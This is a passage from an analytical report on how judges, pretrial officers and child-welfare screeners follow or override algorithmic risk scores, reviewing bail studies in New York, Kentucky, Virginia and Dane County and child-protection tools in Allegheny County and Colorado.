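New York City's Release Assessment, a different tool from the PSA, uses seven factors to score people from 0 to 25. A higher score means a person is more likely to return to court. The judge, prosecutor and defence all receive its recommendation, which is to release the person without conditions, to consider all options, or not to release without conditions.

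The tool predicted well in a validation study of cases from 2022 and 2023, with an AUC of 0.796. Of the released defendants whom the tool had recommended for unconditional release, 90% attended every court date, but judges had chosen whom to release, so this figure leaves out the people they kept in custody.

*Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compared the assessment's recommendations with judges' decisions at 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. "Release" in the table means release without conditions.

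| Charge | Tool recommended release | Judges followed advice to release | Judges followed advice against release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% | 96% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 51% | 89% |
| Misdemeanor | 92% | 83% | 75% |

The first row could show more agreement with recommendations against release than with those for it even if judges ignored the tool, because they unconditionally released only 25% of all people charged with violent felonies. If they had picked that 25% at random, they would have matched 25% of the recommendations for release and 75% of those against. The real figures are somewhat higher, but that could be because judges can see the old warrants and convictions that the score also uses. Goh and colleagues caution that they cannot tell from their data whether judges considered the recommendations at all.

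The figures are still hard to reconcile with the view that judges' trust in a tool depends on its record. Every borough had the same tool with the same validation, yet judges in the Bronx followed 72% of recommendations to release people charged with nonviolent felonies, compared with 39–43% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. In violent felony cases, the share of release recommendations that judges followed fell from 44% in early 2020, before the pandemic, to 33% by the end of that year.

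A defender of the record view could reply that a validation report is not the same as experience. Judges hear about defendants who disappear, but seldom about the nine in ten who keep every appointment. Goh and colleagues recommend training judges and regularly sending them validation results. If judges then agreed with the scores more often, while the law and the public mood stayed the same, the record view would gain some support.

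Judges followed 48% of release recommendations for violent felony assaults but only 11% for firearm and weapons charges. New York law allows judges to set bail only to secure a person's return to court, not because they think the person is dangerous, and people charged with violent felonies return slightly more often than others. Judges who feared bad headlines would behave this way, as the incentive view predicts, and so would judges who cared about public safety despite the law, as the discretion view's argument from goals predicts. The statute also requires judges to consider certain factors, including a history of using or possessing firearms, which makes the pattern harder to interpret.

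The tool recommended release for almost equal shares of Black, Hispanic and white people charged with violent felonies (77–78%). Judges followed that advice for 26% of the Black defendants, 32% of the Hispanic defendants and 43% of the white defendants. The 17-point gap between Black and white defendants shrank to nine points after Goh and colleagues controlled for other differences between cases. Much of the gap arose because judges gave extra weight to criminal history and unstable housing, which the score already included.

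Judges elsewhere also differ widely in how often they follow the same tool. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that 15% of judges followed fewer than 40% of recommendations to release, while 22% followed more than 70%. A judge's area, age and previous occupation helped predict which group they belonged to, but half of the variation was unrelated to anything the researchers could observe about the judges.

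Judges who often followed the tool released more than three times as many defendants as judges who seldom did, and the defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. Racial gaps in detention were smaller where judges followed the tool more. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the stricter judges could release more people without harming public safety, a conclusion that depends on both groups having received similar defendants. The result counts against the discretion view's argument that judges act on facts the tool lacks, since judges who override more should then get better results. It is harder to tell whether particular overrides were errors.

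Large differences between judges can become a legal problem. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) recounts that a federal judge found that local judges in Harris County, Texas, had departed from the pretrial department's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. A federal appeals court agreed that the county's cash-bail system was unconstitutional because individual judges' decisions were arbitrary in practice. On the legitimacy view, overriding a tool can come to look improper.

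### Ignoring a tool without distrusting it

Pruss gives the most detailed account of judges who did not use a tool at all. Of the 15 Pennsylvania judges in the study, who worked in five counties, only two regularly consulted the state's sentencing tool, and neither could recall a case in which it had changed a decision. One judge could not believe that the county had such a tool and phoned a supervisor during the interview. The state sentencing commission's own data also showed no change in judges' behaviour after the tool was introduced.

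The tool's "Additional Information" note was usually a suggestion to order a report on the defendant's background before sentencing. The commission hoped these reports would help judges find candidates for alternatives to prison. But judges already had habits about ordering them, and nearly half of those interviewed did not find the reports useful. A report could take 60 days or longer, and a low-risk defendant might spend that time in jail waiting for a sentence that would have been short anyway.

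About half of the judges worried that a formula ignores a defendant's humanity, and some thought it would reproduce racial bias in arrests. Pruss nevertheless rejects personal distrust as the main reason they ignored the tool. Judges tended to raise these doubts late in the interview, when asked about other concerns, after they had already called the tool unhelpful or said they didn't know where to find it. A small majority also supported risk scores at some stage of the criminal process. Even the enthusiasts ignored this tool, including a self-described "cheerleader" for risk assessment who preferred the more detailed one that the local probation department already used.

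Most judges accepted the state's sentencing guidelines, which restrict them far more than an optional suggestion to order a report. This counts against another explanation Pruss considers, that judges were resisting a threat to their professional power, although one did object to being treated as "a robot".

The argument is persuasive for this tool, but the evidence has limits. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to take part, and people do not always know why they ignore something. None of the four views fits the case well, though the discretion view comes closest, because the tool did not help with anything the judges were trying to decide. The record view hardly applies, because a judge who cannot find a recommendation on the form cannot learn whether it is any good.

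### Using scores for cover

Judges' own accounts may not be fully reliable. In a national survey that Esthappan cites, 79% of judges said they always or often made decisions consistent with a pretrial tool's recommendations. That is hard to reconcile with the court records from Kentucky or New York's felony cases, although the places and tools differ.

Esthappan's interviews suggest how judges can sincerely feel guided by a score they often set aside. One judge described turning straight to the score when there was no time to read the file. Others relied on scores for minor charges but not for serious ones. Esthappan watched one judge interrupt a defence lawyer who was citing a low score. The judge ordered detention because the defendant had carried a gun with an extended magazine. The same judge had earlier complained that the tool did not account for weapons, which clearly illustrates the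 discretion view's argument that judges have information the tool lacks.

Many of the judges worried about publicity. Those in one county spoke of a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid any decision that might put them in it the next day. Scores could help judges defend a decision, and one admitted citing a score to justify releasing a defendant whom the victim wanted locked up. When a score was inconvenient, judges would acknowledge it but give a moral reason for departing from it. Esthappan argues that judges face political consequences if they release someone against the tool's advice and the person is rearrested, but not if they detain someone whom it rated safe.

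This evidence supports both the incentive and legitimacy views, because a judge who tells the courtroom that a validated tool guided the decision avoids blame and makes the decision look impartial. Esthappan emphasises harsh decisions, but the case of the unhappy victim and Albright's results from Kentucky suggest that scores can also protect judges from criticism for lenient ones.

### Overrides before the hearing

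A pretrial officer may change a recommendation before the judge sees it. Riley interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services, 48 of them in Virginia, where pretrial officers interview defendants in jail and fill in the risk assessment. These officers can override its recommendation if they give the court a written reason. State guidelines limit overrides to 15% of recommendations, but officers can get around the limit by describing aggravating circumstances in their report instead of formally overriding the recommendation.

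Some officers overrode the tool because they disagreed with its definition of safety. It predicts missed court dates and new arrests, but one officer recommended against releasing homeless heroin users for fear that they would die. This fits the discretion view, since the officer had a goal that the score did not measure. Other officers overrode the tool to protect themselves. One would not recommend bond for people charged with child sex offences because of the "optics", even though they often had no criminal record. Another recommended against release in rape cases so that any decision to free the defendant would be the judge's, saying "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me". One agency, tired of prosecutors blaming its staff, printed a disclaimer on every report that the recommendation was automatic and did not reflect anyone's professional opinion.

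Riley's interviews do not show how common any of this is, but they closely fit the incentive view. They also complicate it, because these officers work largely out of public sight. The blame they described came from prosecutors as well as the public.

Officers can also influence the score itself. Two officers at the same Virginia agency gave Riley different definitions of employment, one requiring 20 hours of work a week and the other 30. Another officer described changing answers about employment or drug use in borderline cases to see whether the recommendation would change, and sometimes keeping the new answers. If a judge then follows that recommendation, the court's data will show that the judge agreed with the tool, but not that the officer altered the answers.

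## Whether judges' overrides are mistakes

A judge who overrides a risk score may have noticed something the score leaves out, or may have misjudged the defendant. It is hard to tell which, because the judge's decision determines whether anyone finds out how the defendant would behave if released.

### Outcomes nobody observes

Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and detains 20. A tool also recommends detaining 20, but only eight people are on both lists. Following the tool would mean detaining 12 people the judge released, in place of 12 the judge detained. Five of the 12 released defendants reoffended before trial, so following the tool would have prevented five offences. But it would also have freed the 12 the judge detained, and nobody knows how many of them would have reoffended, because they were in jail.

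If 10% of those 12 would have reoffended, committing about one offence, following the tool would have prevented about four offences overall. At 50%, they would have committed six, and following the tool would have added one. Following the tool reduces offences only if the rate is below about 42% (5 out of 12), and the court's records don't contain that rate.

This is the selective labels problem, which also occurs outside courts. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering it while advising a company that made small loans. When an officer had approved a loan against a model's advice, repayment records showed whether the officer or the model was right, but when an officer had refused a loan the model favoured, there was no repayment to check.

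To estimate what would have happened if judges had always followed Virginia's sentencing tool, Stevenson and Doleac assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones of the same age and criminal record. But judges see things that are not in the data. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, gives the examples of remorse and a gang tattoo. If judges jailed people for good reasons of this kind, those people were more dangerous than the data suggested, and the assumption makes the tool look better than it is.

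### Comparing lenient judges with strict ones

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues avoided much of the problem by using differences in leniency among judges in New York City bail cases. Cases were assigned to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100, and 15 of them reoffend. A strict judge releases 80 out of a similar 100, and 12 reoffend. Researchers can use an algorithm to pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90. All ten were released, so their outcomes are known. If six of them reoffended, jailing them too would have left nine reoffenders among the remaining 80, three fewer than among the strict judge's 80. Both approaches detain 20 people, and comparing them doesn't require guessing whether anyone in jail would have reoffended.

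The method does not work for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues ran simulations under a range of assumptions about how much riskier these defendants were than their records suggested.

Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm combined many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the trees before it. They estimated that following it could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. In the simulations, the algorithm could achieve these gains without increasing racial disparities, and could even reduce them. In a 2017 working paper, they reported similar results in national data.

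The study found that strict judges drew the extra people they jailed from all levels of predicted risk, instead of starting with the riskiest defendants. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor crimes and jailing low-risk people accused of serious ones. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges did. Such a model reproduces the judges' general patterns of decision but applies them consistently, so much of the judges' error seems to have come from inconsistency.

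These are estimates of what would happen if an algorithm made every decision. The judges did not see its predictions, so the study can't show how judges use a score when they have one.

### Judges who saw the scores

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each case, the judge received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. The report also contained facts that the algorithm did not use, such as homelessness or a pretrial officer's warning about a threat to a victim. Judges usually decided from this report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

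A strict judge will tend to have fewer failures than a lenient one because the strict judge releases fewer people. To separate skill from strictness, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they compared the results with those of releasing the 85% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who was more cautious than the algorithm but ranked defendants' risk in the same order would get exactly the same results, so any difference must come from ranking defendants differently.

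This still requires estimating how jailed low-scoring defendants would have behaved if released. For each cut-off on the risk score, Angelova and colleagues plotted the judges' release rates against the misconduct rates (missed court dates or new arrests) of the people they released, then extended the trend line to a release rate of 100%. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given cut-off, so the line did not have to extend far. Without the near-random assignment of cases, the researchers could only have assumed that every jailed defendant would have behaved well, or that none would. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could then have been anything from 0% to 98%.

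An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of about six percentage points. On average, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if judges had released the same number of people in order of their risk scores, lowest first. About 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen at random, though that estimate has a standard error of 14 points.

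The averages make this more plausible. Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again. If all defendants had been released, an estimated 14.7% would have done so. Since judges jailed 17% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of the jailed group would have missed court or been arrested again, a lower rate than among those released. The uncertainty is large, and the true figure could be as high as 20%, but even then jailing would have prevented misconduct by only one in five of the people held.

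About one judge in ten beat the algorithm. This was probably not luck, because judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64. The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, had no more experience, and did not differ in politics, sex or race. The only difference in background was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the successful group.

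Successful and unsuccessful judges weighed the facts the algorithm used in almost the same way, so the difference seems to lie in how they used other information. The unsuccessful judges were harder on people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither was a good predictor of misconduct. They were also more willing to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the successful ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less to race.

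Successful judges also set money bail less often and were more likely to order supervision or drug treatment, so some of their advantage may have come from helping defendants behave rather than from predicting who would.

All of these judges knew things that the score left out, as defenders of discretion expect, but only a small minority used that knowledge well. The broken leg in Meehl's example is an easy exception to recognise, but a bail file seldom contains anything so clear. The evidence that people can improve on a score is better for child-welfare workers.

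### The Dane County trial

A randomised trial needs fewer assumptions. In Dane County, court staff gave the judge the PSA's scores and recommendation if the case number was even and withheld them if it was odd. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, the judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family or past.

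The judge granted a signature bond in 705 of the 948 cases with a score and 705 of the 943 without one. The judge agreed with the tool somewhat more often after seeing its advice, so the advice must have made some decisions more lenient and others harsher, with almost no net effect.

Random assignment also makes it possible to check whether the decisions improved. Because the two groups of defendants were alike, about the same share of each would have committed no new crime if released on a signature bond. In the preliminary data, 53.1% of defendants in the group with scores received a signature bond and had no recorded new crime, compared with 52.4% in the group without. The share who had to post cash needlessly must therefore have been about 0.7 points lower with the scores, although nobody can identify those people. The share who received a signature bond and committed a new crime was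 also lower, at 21.3% against 22.4%.

Differences this small could easily be due to chance. In a slightly updated version of the data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or violent new crimes.

They also asked how the tool would have done alone. It never decided a case, but the records limit the possible answers. Among cases without a score, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the tool recommended cash bail, and required cash from 89 for whom the tool recommended a signature bond. At best, all 89 would have behaved well on a signature bond, and following the tool would have spared them needless cash bail. But it would also have imposed needless cash bail on those of the 195 who did behave well. If there were more than 89 of them, the tool would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge,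 however the other 89 would have behaved.

In their full calculation, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool alone would have produced more needless cash bail than the judge, whichever kind of misconduct they considered. The tool and the judge generally did not differ significantly in missed offences. The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a 2024 language model far weaker than current ones, which was also harsher than the judge.

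This finding doesn't necessarily contradict that of Angelova and colleagues, who held the release rate fixed. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail more often than the judge required it. A harsher rule will produce more needless bail even if it ranks defendants well, and the county could make the tool more lenient by changing its local table. The trial therefore shows that, if needless bail is a serious harm, the county's recommendations were too harsh. It doesn't show that the judge was better at telling safe defendants from risky ones.

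Whether the judge or the tool did better depends on how bad a needless bail order is. For violent crime, the judge was clearly better if one needless order is at least 0.35 times as bad as one missed offence. For missed court dates, a needless order has to be at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. Below those values, the data do not show which was better.

The trial also covers one county and very few judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues write of "the same human judge" deciding with and without the score. If that judge was as good as the successful tenth of judges in Angelova and colleagues' city, a score could add little. A judge who sees scores in half of all cases may also learn to guess them in the other half, which would hide part of the scores' effect. The researchers had to assume this did not happen, and they used only each person's first arrest to make the assumption more plausible.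 Still, the small effect fits the wider literature, from which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Other aims and unreliable arrests

These studies count an override as a mistake if it leads to more missed court dates or arrests for the same number of detentions. But according to the discretion view, judges also have other goals, so a judge who predicts the risk correctly may still override the score, for example to keep a mother with her children.

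One reply is that bail law leaves little room for such aims. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, judges were told to consider only the risk of misconduct. Another is that the results hold when researchers allow for particular aims. Kleinberg and colleagues still found gains from using the algorithm after allowing for the possibility that judges wanted to avoid detaining people with jobs or spouses. Angelova and colleagues weighted each offence by its cost to society, in case judges cared mainly about serious crime, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. When they repeated the analysis within groups of defendants of similar race, age, education or charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in every group. The more accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial disparities, so the less accurate judges were not giving up accuracy for racial equality.

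The economist Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that he found systematic prediction errors in at least 20% of judges. Letting an algorithm decide only where judges made such errors would improve on the judges' decisions. If it decided every case, the results could be better or worse, depending on how one weighs crime against detention. Angelova and colleagues' figure is much higher, at 90%, but it comes from a different city, and Rambachan's 20% is a minimum. The 20% figure is probably safer for anyone who doubts that judges pursue only the aims the law allows.

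A judge may still have an aim that nobody thought to test, and the dispute would then be about whether the judge should have had that aim.

Arrests are also an unreliable measure of crime. Police never learn of many crimes, and they arrest some people who have done nothing. Suppose two defendants from different neighbourhoods are each 30% likely to commit a crime, but police catch 50% of offenders in the first neighbourhood and 20% in the second. The defendants' chances of arrest are then 15% and 6%. A tool trained on arrests will rate the first defendant as much riskier, and later arrests will seem to confirm that rating. A judge who correctly treated the two alike would therefore appear to be a worse forecaster than the tool.

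Counting convictions instead of arrests avoids some of this. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* (2025) does so because a conviction requires much stronger evidence, but it acknowledges that convictions miss every crime that goes undetected or never leads to a guilty verdict. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies of missed court dates, which depend less on where the police patrol. Kleinberg and colleagues relied mainly on that outcome, and Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed court dates. Biased arrests are therefore unlikely to be the reason judges appear to perform poorly. No equally clean measure exists for violent crime, which worries judges and the public most.

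### Errors that leave no trace

As the incentive view emphasises, a crime by a released defendant is public, while a needless detention isn't visibly a mistake. The detained defendant may insist it was needless but can't prove it.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of those released reoffend. The judge then becomes stricter and releases only 60, of whom eight reoffend. Of the 20 additional defendants jailed, 16 would have behaved well. The judge sees that four fewer people reoffend, but no one will ever count those 16, so the stricter policy looks to the judge like better judgment.

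Judges do not reliably learn about their own errors, even visible ones. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, when police arrested someone who was already on pretrial release, the new case usually went to a different judge from the one who had released the person. Judges therefore saw each other's failures, and some overreacted. After hearing a case in which a released defendant faced a new charge of serious violence, the less successful judges cut their release rate for unrelated defendants by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the successful judges' rate hardly changed. Across all judges, the extra detentions fell mainly on people the algorithm rated as low risk, and the misconduct rate did not detectably improve.

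This may be why experience made no difference to judges' accuracy. The two kinds of error also harm different people. D'Amour notes that in lending, visible errors cost the lender money, while invisible ones harm applicants who were refused. In bail, visible errors harm victims and the judge's reputation, while invisible ones harm people in jail. A recommendation to release gives the judge some protection from blame for a visible error, which is how Albright explains the more lenient decisions in Kentucky.

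One-sided feedback also makes it hard for judges to trust a tool. If a judge follows a recommendation to detain, nobody learns whether it was right, but if the judge releases the defendant instead, the outcome is visible and usually seems to prove the tool wrong. Angelova and colleagues' figures imply that about 29% of defendants released against the algorithm's advice missed court or were arrested again, compared with about 14% of those released in line with it. The algorithm had correctly identified a riskier group, but about seven in ten of them had no such problem, so a judge going by memory could easily conclude that the tool overestimates risk.

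Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback on released defendants who later misbehaved. This would help judges learn which warning signs matter, but they would learn nothing from it about the people they jailed.

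## How child-welfare workers use risk scores

Child-welfare hotline workers learn even less than judges about how their decisions turn out. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024) reports that workers in Allegheny County don't hear what happened to a family, whether or not they sent an investigator, except in the rare cases where a child dies or nearly dies. Even so, these workers seem to override their risk scores more successfully than most bail judges do.

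### How the Allegheny tool works

Pennsylvania law requires an investigation whenever a report alleges abuse as the state defines it. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool therefore matters only for the other reports, which mostly concern neglect. Workers investigate a little under half of these. Before August 2016 they could look up a family's history in the county's records, but they had little guidance on how to use it, and the county could not tell whether they had looked. They mostly considered the child's age and what the caller alleged.

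For each child in the household, the tool combines data from the same records about the child, the parents, other household members and the alleged perpetrator. The data include earlier reports, contact with courts and jails, use of other county services and birth records, but not race. The model uses these data to score each child's risk of being removed from home by court order within two years if the county investigates. The worker sees only the highest score in the household, so if three children score 6, 9 and 17, the worker sees 17.

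The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again, and showed the higher of the two scores. The designers dropped the prediction of repeat reports in 2018, after noting problems with using it to measure harm.

The worker who takes the call reads the family's records and makes a recommendation before running the tool. A supervisor then makes the final decision. When a case defaults to investigation, the screen shows "High Risk Protocol" instead of a number, and a supervisor who decides not to investigate must document the reasons.

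The tool changed which families the county investigated. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%, but that it rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after it among reports that scored high enough for the default to apply, and fell among those with low and moderate scores. At the earlier rate, workers would have left 42 of every 100 high-scoring reports uninvestigated. If the tool only ever moved workers towards investigating these reports, it changed their decision on 13 of those 42. Reliance, as defined earlier, was therefore about 31%, compared with roughly 19% for the judge in Dane County. Both are rough estimates, and the Allegheny figure comes from a comparison over time instead of a randomised trial.

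### When the scores were wrong

For at least its first year and a half, the tool showed wrong scores for some families. Its queries to the county's databases sometimes returned zero when the correct number of earlier reports was, for example, three. Most scores were still correct or nearly so, but some were much too low and a smaller number were too high. The workers did not know about the fault.

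*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* tested whether workers followed the tool blindly by comparing the scores they saw, some of which were wrong, with scores recalculated from the correct data. Among reports displayed as 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. If they had simply followed the screen, the two rates would have been the same. Workers also investigated reports that should have triggered the high-risk default about equally often, however low the displayed score was.

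The extra investigations seem to have been justified. Among the investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the agency later provided services in more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. The caseworkers who decided whether to provide services had not seen the scores.

Workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports that the screen marked for mandatory investigation and 57% of those it marked by mistake. Supervisors overrode the other 43% of the mistaken marks, even though each override took extra work. It is hard to say how many of the 57% were investigated in error, since workers might have investigated some of those families anyway.

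These workers could correct for a fault without noticing it, because the right information was still in the county's records and they had usually read it before they saw the score. In this report's terms, they relied on the tool to some extent but did not trust it, because they kept checking. Such checking catches errors in facts that a worker can look up, but it would be much less likely to catch an error in the model itself, such as giving too much weight to an old arrest.

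The workers in this study had mostly learned the job without a score, so it was unclear whether new recruits would be as careful. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) compared 11 senior screeners who had worked at the hotline before the tool arrived with 16 juniors who had started afterwards, along with 49 temporary workers. Their data covered nearly 29,000 reports from December 2016 to the end of 2019.

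Junior workers followed the score slightly more closely than senior workers. Among otherwise similar reports, each extra point on the score raised the chance of an investigation by 0.8 percentage points for seniors and 1.1 for juniors. Over the whole scale from 1 to 20, that amounts to about 15 percentage points for seniors and 21 for juniors. Seniors were also more likely to investigate at any given score, by about six percentage points at a score of 13, close to the average. This could reflect experience, but supervisors said they sometimes gave seniors the more complex cases.

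Cheng and Chouldechova found no significant difference between junior and more experienced workers in how they handled wrong scores. Workers were about 12 percentage points more likely to investigate when the score they saw was too low than when the same score was correct, and about four points less likely when it was too high. The juniors had been in the job for two years at most, so this does not rule out a loss of skill over a longer period.

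The difference between 12 points and four may mean that inflated scores are harder to spot. It could also mean that staff worry more about missing a child in danger than about making an unnecessary visit. As with judges, they may have weighed the harms, or they may fear blame.

### What the workers distrusted

For *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues observed and interviewed 13 Allegheny County screeners and supervisors in July 2021. Nine of the 13 said the tool gave scores that were too high to families with a lot of official contact and too low to families with little. One said that a poor family would score higher than a similar family with private insurance, because "those people go to private therapists" and the county has no record of it. The county has replied that receiving public benefits was associated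 with lower scores for 45% of families. By the time of the interviews, the tool no longer used benefit records, but it still used other records that poorer families are more likely to have.

Workers also complained that the score took too little account of what the caller had just reported. In one case, a teenager's family had several earlier reports and had used public mental health services more than 50 times, and the score was 20. But the teenager was already in custody, so the screener saw no point in sending someone to the home. This closely fits Meehl's broken-leg example. In another case, the tool recommended against investigating a mother who had allegedly withheld her daughter's psychiatric medicine. The screener overrode it because the allegation was serious and someone had reported the same thing before.

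Some of the workers' distrust was about the outcome the tool predicts, which is whether a court will place a child in foster care within two years. Workers pointed out that courts place some teenagers in care because of conflict with their parents, not abuse. One added that the agency's own involvement raises the risk of removal, "because we're the only ones that can remove the children". When workers screened reports, they asked about immediate dangers, such as whether there was food in the fridge or whether a parent was using drugs, and few of their questions had much to do with what a court might later decide.

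The workers' accuracy is difficult to compare with the tool's. Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions of workers who could see the scores with a simple rule of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. They counted a decision to investigate as correct if the child was removed from home within two years or reported again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. The rule was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. But removals and repeat reports depend partly on what the workers decided, and they are close to the outcomes the tool was trained to predict, while the workers were trying to predict something else.

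Workers may still have underrated the score. Cheng and colleagues cite research showing that children with higher scores more often go to hospital with injuries, so the score does carry information about physical harm. The interviews best fit the discretion view, since workers knew facts and had goals that the tool didn't account for. Workers seldom saw any record of the tool's results, so a bad record can't have been the main source of their distrust.

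### Overrides and racial gaps

Allegheny's workers departed from the score in ways that narrowed a racial gap, whereas in Kentucky's courts a lenient recommendation helped Black defendants less than white ones. Cheng and colleagues calculate that investigating every case with a score of 15 or more would have meant investigating 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The workers actually investigated 62% of Black children and 53% of white children, a gap of nine points.

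Workers narrowed the racial gap in investigation rates by overriding scores in both directions for both races. Despite high scores, they declined to investigate 22.3% of all Black children and 17.6% of all white children. Despite lower scores, they investigated 13.1% of all Black children and, by subtraction, about 19.5% of all white children. Overall, the overrides lowered the investigation rate for Black children by nine percentage points and raised it for white children by two. Seven of the 13 workers told researchers they did not base decisions on a family's race, although five screeners said they allowed for racial bias in who gets reported. Black families in the county have more contact with public agencies on average, so a worker who discounts that contact will narrow the gap without considering race.

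Rittenhouse and colleagues call this comparison purely theoretical, because the tool's designers did not intend it to work without human supervision. They instead used almost 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019 to compare workers' decisions before and after the tool was introduced. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving white children. The gap narrowed afterward by 3.3 points, or 31%. Among reports with the same score, it narrowed by 48%.

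The default to investigate at the top of the scale, where most of the change occurred, probably explains how a tool with a 20-point gap of its own could reduce an 11-point gap. Suppose workers without the tool investigate 70% of high-scoring Black families and 60% of high-scoring white families, and the default raises these figures to 78% and 75%. More families of both races are investigated, but the gap between families with the same score shrinks from ten points to three. This can happen even if the tool gives high scores to more Black families than white ones. If the tool made every decision, it would widen the overall gap, but as a default that workers can override, it may make the treatment of similar families more even.

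The evidence that the gap narrowed is stronger than the evidence that the tool caused the change. There was no comparable group of reports unaffected by the tool, and Cheng and colleagues note that other policies changed around the same time. The overall gap widened again in later years, although the reduction among high-scoring families lasted. Two of the three researchers on the Rittenhouse study disclose that they built the tool.

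A smaller racial gap would not be an improvement if it came from workers missing more children in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues looked at cases where workers did not investigate a report and the child entered foster care within six months. These cases fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of reports about white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% of reports about Black children. Foster care placement depends on the agency's own decisions, so this is only a rough measure of harm.

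### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills avoided that problem by using hospital records. Their trial in a large Colorado county, described in a paper revised in February 2026, followed 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports between November 2020 and March 2022. The first time a family was reported during the trial, a random draw determined whether workers could see its scores. The same assignment applied if anyone reported the family again.

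Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to go through new reports. One member read out the allegation, then another, typically the supervisor, looked up the scores. The screen showed no scores for families in the control group. Workers didn't have to consult the tool or follow it. When a score was available, teams looked at it at least 73% of the time. That figure comes from their notes, so the true share may be higher.

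The tool came from the same group of developers as Allegheny's and also predicted removal within two years. Its AUC was 0.76. A score of 20 meant a 48% chance of removal, a score of 15 meant 14%, and a score of 1 meant less than 0.5%. The designers left the current allegation out of the model, so workers always had important information that the score did not reflect.

The table shows how hospital visits differed for children whose teams had access to the tool. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

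| Type of hospital visit | Average per child without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 0.54 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 0.17 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.14 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 0.08 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |

None of the six results is statistically significant on its own, including the 21% fall in injury admissions that Grimon and Mills emphasise, but all six are in the direction of less harm. The researchers combined them into an equally weighted index of harm, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). That is about a ninth of the difference in the index between children who entered foster care during the trial and those who did not.

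The researchers chose the six outcomes before the trial but not the method of combining them, and the result depends somewhat on that method. A simple count of the visits fell by 13% (p = 0.10). In the strongest result, having the tool cut a child's chance of being among the 1% with the most harm by 60% (p = 0.004), but the researchers had not planned that test in advance. They found no significant change in repeat reports or removals, and the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals. The tool probably reduced harm, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

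The results on inequality are weaker. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income appeared to shrink by half or more, but none of these changes was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result, which Grimon and Mills now attribute to an error in how a software command handled the data. They also found that without the tool, teams were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, and that the gap nearly disappeared with the tool. But the sample included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23.

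### How an unfollowed score could help

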